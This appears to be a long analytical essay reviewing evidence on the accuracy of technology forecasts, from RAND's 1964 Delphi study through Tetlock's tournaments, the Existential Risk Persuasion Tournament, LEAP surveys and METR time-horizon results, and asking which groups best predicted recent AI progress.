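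Mullins's test doesn't support her conclusion that every method beat uninformed guessing. She estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time. After she removed extreme errors, 10 of 58 expert forecasts (17%) succeeded, when guessing would have produced about 12 successes. The test showed only that the experts did not do significantly worse than guessing, which is not evidence that they did better.

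In the earlier study, Fye and colleagues found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, even if the dates were wrong. They concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. In the 2018 data, however, only 19 of the 58 events in the expert forecasts (33%) had happened at all, compared with 52 of 78 (67%) for quantitative trends. This makes the earlier conclusion doubtful, but it isn't enough to reverse it, because the experts' results again come almost entirely from the RAND report.

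None of these researchers could compare specialists with other people who had answered the same questions. In an Austrian study, Tichy compared the answers of people with different levels of expertise, but did not check those answers against what later happened.

Armstrong and Sotala tried to compare the accuracy of AI predictions by experts and non-experts. In the post about Michie's poll, Armstrong recalls that their earlier analysis found little difference. People have often repeated this result, but it dates from the early 2010s, when most of the predicted dates were still in the future and the accuracy of those predictions couldn't yet be measured. Similar dates from experts and non-experts don't show whether either group is right.

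Dividing forecasters into experts and non-experts can also hide differences among the experts, such as the gap between researchers working on general AI and other AI researchers. The combined forecasts of these two groups might resemble those of non-experts more than either group's forecasts do alone.

### What makes old forecasts hard to score

In his 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from old long-range forecasts. He even advised readers not to draw major conclusions from Mullins's study, which Open Philanthropy had paid for.

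Vague wording is the most obvious problem in judging these forecasts. The 1964 RAND report predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, without saying how often a forecast had to be right. It also predicted a central data store with "wide access". If that means thousands of people, the prediction came true decades earlier than if it means billions. Some predictions seemed to have come true already when they were made. The RAND experts expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's team assumed it had misunderstood the experts.

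Vague forecasts leave room for generous grading, especially when forecasters grade their own work. The futurist Andy Hines reports on his blog that he and his colleagues scored about 67% for their forecasts, and that Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his, with only 3% wrong. Albright's outside judges counted less than half of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts as successful. These were different forecasts, so we can't attribute the whole gap to lenient grading. The TechCast project, which asks experts when technologies will reach 30% of their potential users in industrialised countries, reports average errors of only one to three years on ten-year forecasts. However, Kott and Perconti say that expert opinion apparently also decided whether the technologies had reached that level.

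People also tend to check forecasts that are already famous. Muehlhauser observes that writers will list a few impressive successes or a few embarrassing failures, depending on whether they think long-range forecasting works. In 2014 the press praised the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov for the accuracy of his 1964 predictions about that year, but Kott and Perconti knew of no one who had counted how many were right.

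Even an honest count of correct forecasts means little without a baseline. In 1981 researchers sorted 18 possible developments in mental health care into nine that would happen within thirty years and nine that would not. They were right about 13 of the 18, or 72%, which looks similar to the military result. But someone tossing a coin would get nine right on average, and at least 13 about 5% of the time. Nobody knows how someone tossing a coin, or an ordinary newspaper reader in 1995, would have scored on the military forecasts.

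Few forecasters said how sure they were, and when they did, graders could drop their caveats. One of the military authors discussed his uncertainty at length, but Kott and Perconti reduced statements such as "it is possible, if research goes well" to a plain claim that the technology would exist by 2020. The average grade of 0.76 therefore doesn't show whether he was too cautious or overconfident. If three-quarters of his forecasts came true, he was too cautious if he thought each had a 40% chance, but overconfident if he was sure of them all.

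Forecasters also had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser found that even the best-known long-range forecasting studies were apparently never checked by the people who made or paid for them. Evaluations are still few compared with the number of foresight projects, according to Ahmed and ElSabry's *Evaluating the Performance of Foresight Studies* (2024).

### How far off, and in which direction

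Fye and colleagues concluded that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, and so did Mullins. For the 236 events in Mullins's sample that had happened, the forecast dates were off by about six years on average, with an average bias of about one year too late. These averages combine her figures for all the methods, and not all the events were technologies. Ahmed and ElSabry cite research in which short-term forecasts are too optimistic and long-term ones too pessimistic. Mullins found no such trend among forecasts of ten years or more.

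But Mullins's averages leave out the other 187 forecasts in her sample, or 44%, because the error in years can't be calculated for events that had not happened. If a forecaster predicts ten inventions for 2000, and four arrive in 1995 while six have not arrived, the forecasts will be measured as five years too late on average, even though most of them were too early or simply wrong.

At least two-thirds of the RAND experts' 58 forecast dates were too early. When Mullins's team checked, 39 of the events had still not happened, although all had been due by about 2000, and some may never happen. The 19 events that did happen came on average six years before the forecast dates, so counting only those makes the experts look pessimistic.

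Lists of technologies expected by a fixed year have the opposite problem, because they can show only errors of optimism. More than half of the innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list failed to arrive on time, but forecasters left out any technology that they expected after 2000 or never thought of. Kott and Perconti consider such omissions the more serious gap in their own study, since an enemy may acquire an important weapon that a country failed to foresee. Nobody has counted how many technologies the forecasters missed.

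The technologies that people chose to predict therefore arrived late, or not at all, more often than they arrived early. Nobody can calculate the average error in years, because many of these technologies still have not arrived. To correct the RAND report's predictions in 1964, a reader would have had to cross out about two-thirds of them and move the rest forward by six years, without knowing which predictions belonged in which group.

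## Do generalist forecasters do better than specialists?

To find out whether specialists predict better than other people, researchers have to ask both groups the same questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this in politics, and his results are the main reason many people now trust generalist forecasters more than experts. People often claim more for these results than he did. Later comparisons, including one about technology, have mostly found small differences, and which group does better depends on the subject.

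### Tetlock's political experts

In the 1980s Tetlock began asking government officials, journalists and academics to forecast political and economic events. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping it or gaining it at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. The project ran for almost 20 years so that he could check the answers. Collins's *Expert Political Judgment* summarises Tetlock's 2005 book. The experts, who typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience, barely beat someone who gave every outcome one chance in three. They forecast no better in their own field than outside it.

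The experts in Tetlock's study struggled to beat people from other fields and had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past frequencies, but the study never showed their forecasts to be worthless, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024). Tetlock therefore rejects the popular reading that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. He called the people from other fields "dilettantes", but they also had doctorates and were forecasting outside their precise area, as Gavin Leech found when he and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence for the consultancy Arb (*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, 2022). The only real novices were Berkeley undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts. The study therefore doesn't support the other popular reading, that well-read amateurs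 can beat experts.

Tetlock's study found that knowing a lot about one region added little to a good general knowledge of politics, but how people thought did matter. Tetlock called experts who applied one big idea to everything hedgehogs, and those who drew on many smaller ideas foxes. The foxes forecast better, partly because they were readier to change their minds. When events surprised them, foxes moved their probabilities 59% as far as the evidence warranted, and hedgehogs moved theirs 19%. If the evidence warranted a move from 20% to 60%, a fox would have reached about 44% and a hedgehog about 28%.

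None of this transfers easily to technology. Most of the questions were about events no more than five years ahead, and no superforecasters took part, because nobody had yet identified any. Politics also has few reliable laws for a specialist to know. A scholar of Soviet politics in 1985 had less solid evidence about the future than an engineer has about next year's reactor after watching a material fail at high temperature.

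### Did superforecasters beat the intelligence agencies by 30%?

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a forecasting tournament that Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won easily. In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. People have cited the figure ever since as proof that superforecasters beat experts.

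The study they usually cite for it is a 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, who managed the IARPA programme, and colleagues. The full study can't have been Ignatius's source, because fewer than 20% of its 139 questions had closed when his column appeared, according to *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, by Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler. Both work for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, and Koehler is the former diplomat who did badly on China.

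Goldstein's team compared forecasts by intelligence analysts with forecasts by Tetlock's volunteers. The analysts used points to buy and sell shares in possible outcomes on an internal prediction market, and the price of a share served as the group's forecast. The volunteers gave their probabilities directly, and Tetlock's team combined them in about twenty ways. The best method had an average Brier score (a measure of error) of 0.15, which was 34.7% lower than the market's 0.23.

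The volunteers were a mixture of superforecasters and ordinary participants, so this wasn't a test of superforecasters specifically. The best method gave more weight to volunteers with good records and pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, but nobody tried it on the analysts. Leech and Yagudin point out that the two groups did about equally well when the volunteers used a prediction market, as the analysts had. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Because the outcome depended on how the volunteers' forecasts were combined, the comparison may not have been much of a test of the people themselves.

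Good Judgment partly answers this with results from the following year, when superforecasters had their own market. That market was about as accurate as the best method on the same questions. If the same had been true a year earlier, superforecasters in a market would have beaten analysts in a market by about a third. But this comparison combines results from two different years, and no analysts took part in the second.

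The analysts may not have been forecasting as specialists either. They chose which questions to answer, so an expert on the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the rouble, outside their field, which would make specialists look worse than they are. The analysts were also a small, self-selected part of the intelligence community. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019) suggests that the market may have attracted the community's better forecasters, which would make specialists look better than they are.

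Leech and Yagudin looked for every study that compared skilled forecasters with experts and found surprisingly few. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. An unpublished extension of that study was the only one to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

### Forecasts of up to 25 years

Tetlock had also collected some much longer-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and confirm it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022 all of these forecasts could be scored. Four of the 13 people in the first group and 11 of the 34 in the second had worked professionally on nuclear weapons or their spread, and nine in the second group had written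 about secession or border disputes. The others were well-educated generalists.

The table shows the 25-year forecasts.

| | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability for countries that became declared nuclear powers | 72% | 52% |
| Average probability for countries that did not | 9% | 13% |
| Brier score, nuclear weapons | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Average probability for borders that changed | 37% | 41% |
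| Average probability for borders that did not | 14% | 14% |
| Brier score, borders | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Nuclear specialists were clearly better than generalists at predicting which countries would get the bomb, but specialists on borders had no advantage. The nuclear specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they gave a country a better than even chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the nuclear specialists to exaggerate the danger, since it made the specialists' work look important.

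In notes from 1997, one participant described India and Pakistan as on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and North Korea as "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Judging by the forecasts, other specialists held similar views and outsiders did not. The researchers favour the explanation that building a bomb relies on well-understood engineering principles, while nobody has a comparable theory of why borders move. If that is right, specialists' knowledge should help more in forecasting technology than it did in most of Tetlock's earlier work.

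I would be a mistake to lean on this too hard.

The result depends on only three countries, two of which tested within weeks of each other. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The specialists also did better on the three countries that tested, so their advantage didn't come only from ruling out obvious cases like Sweden. The bomb had existed since 1945, so participants were forecasting who would copy a technology, which is easier than forecasting when someone will invent one.

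### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The fullest comparison that includes new technology is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other accounts reverse the numbers.) The experts typically worked on these risks at universities, research labs or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), so many were probably not technologists.

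Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged the groups and asked everyone to forecast again. Participants could win prizes for accuracy, and they also had an incentive to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. With so few questions, the comparison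 could have missed a modest difference between experts and superforecasters, but probably not a large one.

The two groups tied overall, but there were two differences between them, one in favor of each group. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

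| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each outcome is scored as having happened or not, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82, where lower is better. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts were less wrong, but anyone who planned around their forecasts would still have been unprepared.

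Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and this time the experts missed by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

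In all six cases, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow. This could be because the experts knew more about AI and less about the obstacles to selling hydrogen. It could also be because experts were more optimistic about every technology in their field, and AI happened to be the one that progressed quickly. Six results can't separate these explanations, especially since the four AI results are closer to one result than to four, because anyone who in 2022 expected AI to improve quickly would have done well on all of them.

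Individual forecasters in neither group beat either of two simple rules, which assumed that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence of beating the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Forecasting when a new technology will arrive, however, requires predicting when such a rule will fail.

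### Does short-run skill carry over?

Forecasters' records would be most useful if we could use them to decide whose distant forecasts to believe. The institute looked for a link in the XPT by comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants did not lean consistently towards high or low estimates of risk.

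This shows that short-run records can't settle the argument between the optimists and the pessimists. Short-run skill may still help with long-run questions, since nobody knows yet who was right about 2100. The records may also be too imprecise to reveal a connection, because participants' scores were similar and 38 questions are not many for ranking 169 people.

Tetlock's 25-year forecasts are the closest thing to direct evidence that an early lead in accuracy can last. Nuclear specialists were slightly more accurate than the others on the 5-year questions, with a Brier score of 0.02 against 0.03, and their lead was larger at 25 years. Because the specialists held the lead, this evidence is hard to use as support for deferring to generalists. The lead also did not last on a harder question, the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists gave lower figures than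 the others for the first 10 and 25 years, but nearly the same figures for 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%).

More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83, both poor scores. If he doesn't, their scores will differ by less than 0.01, and we will learn almost nothing about which group to trust.

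### Deferring to generalists on something new

The best argument for deferring to superforecasters is that researchers have measured their skill. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that people who reached the top 2% in one year of the IARPA tournament usually stayed there, so their success was not just luck. They tended to be open-minded and spent more time than others thinking and updating their forecasts. They also have no career or company that depends on an early date, and they can read what specialists publish.

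But specialists can be slow to notice that they are wrong. Hickman reports that many superforecasters with expertise in a subject have had Koehler's experience, and say that detailed knowledge makes it harder to recognise when events have undermined what they know. She thinks this gets worse the further ahead they forecast.

The argument against deferring to superforecasters is that they earned their records on a different kind of question. Most of those questions asked about the next few months, in areas with plenty of precedents, and usually nothing dramatic happened. About 70% of the yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve "no". Metaculus tells its own AI forecasters that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most questions, but a transformative technology is a large change to the status quo, so the habit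 that helped superforecasters earn their records could make their predicted dates too late.

Suppose a forecasting tournament asks 100 questions, each about whether some dramatic change will happen, and five of the changes happen. A cautious forecaster who gives every change a 1% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.049, where lower is better. A bolder one who gives every change a 20% chance gets 0.070. The cautious forecaster would win the tournament, even though the bolder one did better on the five changes that happened, scoring 0.64 on them against 0.98.

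Judging forecasters only on the big changes would also be a mistake, because it rewards anyone who gives high probabilities to everything. In this example, neither forecaster has any idea which five changes are coming. The same problem affects the XPT's results on AI, where the experts look good partly because all four outcomes were cases of rapid progress. The hydrogen and carbon-capture questions are a useful check on that.

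A good score on rare events can also depend on luck. Tetlock's nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat by 2007, and the others gave 13%. The specialists scored better because there was no attack, but they would have scored worse if there had been one. We can't tell from one outcome which group estimated the risk more accurately. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that ordinary tournaments suit such questions poorly, because feedback is slow and short-run events that can stand in for long-run ones are hard to find.

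Much of the disagreement is about whether a good forecasting record reflects general skill or familiarity with a certain kind of question. The evidence for general skill is fairly strong across subjects. An October 2026 EconoTimes report, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, which found that the crowds were well calibrated overall. But the researchers found systematic errors in some of the most consequential areas, and the longest questions ran for years rather than decades.

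Leech and Yagudin suspected in 2022, with only 40% confidence, that specialist knowledge would help in forecasting machine learning, because people can't predict what larger models will do without understanding how they work. The XPT's AI results have since fit their suspicion. They proposed recruiting machine-learning specialists who enjoy forecasting and selecting the accurate ones, to avoid choosing between knowledge and a track record. They also thought, with 33% confidence, that expertise plus some basic training and regular practice was enough to match the best forecasters.

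### AI systems as generalist forecasters

In 2026 AI systems caught up with the best human generalists on ordinary forecasting questions. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

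Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had given their answers in 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update. It also suspected AI systems of copying market prices, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The company sells human forecasts, but these are fair criticisms of the benchmark. *The Copier Line* adds that of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the market price they were shown and none demonstrably beat it.

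Metaculus runs a comparison between professional forecasters and AI systems that avoids most of these problems. Each season, ten professionals answer new questions and can discuss them with one another, while the AI systems can't see their answers. The score compares the probabilities that the human and AI teams assigned to the actual outcomes, with 0 meaning a tie.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
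|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the AI team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did (for example, 41% instead of 50%). A score of −0.26 means a probability a quarter of one percent lower. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' remaining lead was far too small to distinguish from chance, although they took the top four individual places. De Neufville had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now works with an AI forecasting company and thinks the two are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

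AI forecasts are already much faster and cheaper than hiring a team of superforecasters, which takes weeks and thousands of dollars. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes asking an AI system how likely a new project was to help halve the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and put the chance at 7%. A second company's system put it at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5% to 10%.

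The first system's reasoning resembled a careful generalist's response to a technologist's date. It began with the project's own plan, which put products on the market in five to seven years or more, and then covered what would still have to happen: large trials, regulatory approval, and millions of people using a nasal spray to avoid a mild illness. Anyone can now get this kind of second opinion on a company's promised date, and get a new one whenever the news changes.

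But the agreement between the three forecasts shows only that the machines forecast like human generalists, and it is very little evidence about colds in 2040. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that researchers still need to learn how much less accurate AI forecasters become on less traditional questions. Earlier, when two systems gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI, which his own movement was working for, he decided that the question was probably outside what they were good at. He may be right, but he admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time their forecasts conflicted with his view of the world.

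Like human generalists, AI forecasters work mostly from published sources, so they lack technologists' unpublished knowledge, and their forecasts reflect any selective reporting in those sources. If their training and instructions lead them to expect little change, they will tend to predict that breakthroughs will come later than they do.

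## Which groups came closest on AI progress since 2022?

AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in the summer of 2022, and the XPT ended that October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both sets of forecasts therefore date from just before AI progress sped up. Later surveys show how much the views of similar groups changed afterward.

### The researchers' date moved by thirteen years

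In 2022 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would, by 2060, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. By October 2023 the date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

| Combined forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
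| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The shift to 2047 seems to be a real change of opinion. AI Impacts invited authors from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four new venues gave almost the same date as the others. The format of the question can't explain the shift either. Even with the format that produced later dates, the 50% point in 2023 was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the two formats combined in 2022.

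The researchers changed their minds much less about particular tasks. They estimated when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do each task within a year, if it chose to. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the average date moved one year earlier, and 11 of the dates moved later. These dates had less room to move because in 2023 respondents already gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

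AI can now do some of these tasks, so we can check the forecasts. One task was writing short, readable Python programs for jobs such as sorting a list. Researchers surveyed in 2022 expected this in about 2027, and those surveyed in 2023 expected it in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, AI could perhaps do it in 2023 and definitely by 2024. So the 2022 respondents expected to wait about five years for something that took one or two. The 2023 respondents also gave even odds that by 2028 AI could build a website that handles payments, and the same odds that it could fine-tune a language model (adapt it with further training) from a one-sentence instruction. Both probably arrived early too, given how well AI systems could program by late 2026.

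Researchers' earlier forecasts had erred in both directions. When Alexander reviewed the 2016 survey about six years later, he found that the experts had expected six milestones too early and six too late, and he called their overall record "just right". By then, AI had started writing school essays but still couldn't fold laundry. Researchers may have become more cautious just before progress sped up, since 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

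In December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, AI Impacts again surveyed more than 1,000 researchers. They still expected some advances to take decades, with a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, whereas each AI Impacts survey reached a different set. LEAP's organisers can therefore tell whether answers changed because people changed their minds or because different people replied. When it began in 2025, its 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about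 1,400 members of the public.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a LEAP question for the first time, asking people to rate how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards rank 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters started out more sceptical than the experts, but their average rose about twice as much, which halved the gap.

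The averages don't show that 15% of the experts and superforecasters raised their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

By then the superforecasters no longer gave later dates than the experts. Their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, against the experts' 2050. That three-year difference is trivial compared with the median expert's uncertainty, which ranged from a 25% chance by 2039 to a 75% chance by 2065. For eight-hour software tasks, the superforecasters' median date was two years earlier than the experts', while the public's, 2037, was seven years later.

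We can't check some of these dates for decades, but the panel has already predicted far too little progress on shorter-term questions. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a test of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

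That jump was less dramatic than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems at the time. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, or 33%. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Still, the experts had expected a score of 33% to take five years.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It records how long skilled people take to complete more than a hundred software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the system to succeed four times out of five. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives a 50% horizon, which is longer because systems fail more often on long tasks. A system with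 a three-hour horizon may need much less than three hours to do a task that takes a person that long.

When LEAP's spring 2026 survey opened on April 20, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. For the experts' median to be right, the record could rise by only another 18 minutes by the end of the year.

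The panel could have done better by extending the trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. METR's earlier results had shown horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, 1.5 hours in April would become about 6.4 hours by the end of December. Todd, also on the panel, predicted 6 hours and wrote in October that this seemed on track.

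Growth has since been slightly faster than that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months and puts the longest 50% horizon of any public model at 27 hours. We can't compare the 27 hours directly with LEAP's forecasts, because it is based on a lower success rate and a new, harder set of tasks, but it leaves little doubt that the panel's medians were too low.

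The measure may overstate progress on work that can't be checked automatically. In the same update, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. People who expected slow progress towards AI that could replace a human colleague may therefore have been less wrong than LEAP's record on task length suggests.

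### Todd's scoring

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of results up to October 2026. He used questions with a number and a date, many of them from LEAP, and checked whether each group had predicted too much or too little. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

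| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard programming test, end of 2026 | 14% (experts), 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in spring 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

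*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI quickly takes over AI research, was an unusually bold forecast but still underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Todd reports that events overall had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which made it one of the most accurate forecasts. However, most of the cautious forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on output or employment in the wider economy by then.

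These comparisons show the direction of the errors better than they show which group was best. Most of the questions concern the same burst of progress, so anyone who expected it would have done well on nearly all of them. The gap between experts and superforecasters was also small on some questions, and superforecasters were slightly closer on task length. Todd was also grading himself. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics had accused him of believing company hype, so he had a reason to welcome the finding that the leaders were nearly right. But he also reports his own wrong forecasts, two of which predicted much slower progress than occurred.

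Todd's rule of thumb for the leaders is that if they said something would happen in six months, a reader who expected it in six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. Whether that error is small depends on how it grows with the length of the forecast. In January 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that AGI would probably arrive during the current US president's term, which ends in January 2029. If leaders' predictions run up to a year late regardless of the forecast's length, AGI would arrive by January 2030. If developments take up to three times as long as leaders predicted, it would arrive by 2037.

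### Which claims to count

People who have checked the leaders' best-known claims one by one are much less impressed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September 2026, and only one had come true. Three of the four failures came from company leaders:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.
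- Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025.
- Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The success came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about AI, who predicted that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

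The results were similar in a larger collection, *2025 in AI predictions*, in which jessicata graded 11 predictions about 2025, mostly from researchers and commentators. Eight expected too much progress, one was partly right, and jessicata's own expected too little. The only clear success was from the sceptic Gary Marcus, who predicted that no single system would manage more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of the year.

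These results conflict with Todd's mainly because they cover different claims. As jessicata points out, people who make notable predictions about the next year or so are more likely to believe that AI will soon be impressive. Such selective reporting works against the leaders because it fills the list with their boldest remarks. LEAP's organisers chose the questions before they knew the answers and required everyone to answer them.

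Forecasts with early dates are also settled first. All five of the ledger's settled forecasts were for 2025 or earlier. The open ones include Demis Hassabis's estimate that AGI is five to ten years away and Yann LeCun's that human-level AI is about a decade away. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, so counting only settled forecasts leaves out one of the more cautious company leaders. His estimate also makes it hard to treat "company leaders" as one group, since Musk was predicting superhuman AI within a year or two at about the same time.

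Which group came closest also depends on how forecasts are scored. Suppose a company leader predicts something in six months, a sceptic predicts it in ten years, and it happens in eighteen months. The leader is wrong by one year and the sceptic by eight and a half, so the leader's forecast was far more useful to a company deciding when to prepare. But a list of hits and misses would show both as wrong, or only the leader if nobody wrote down the sceptic's forecast.

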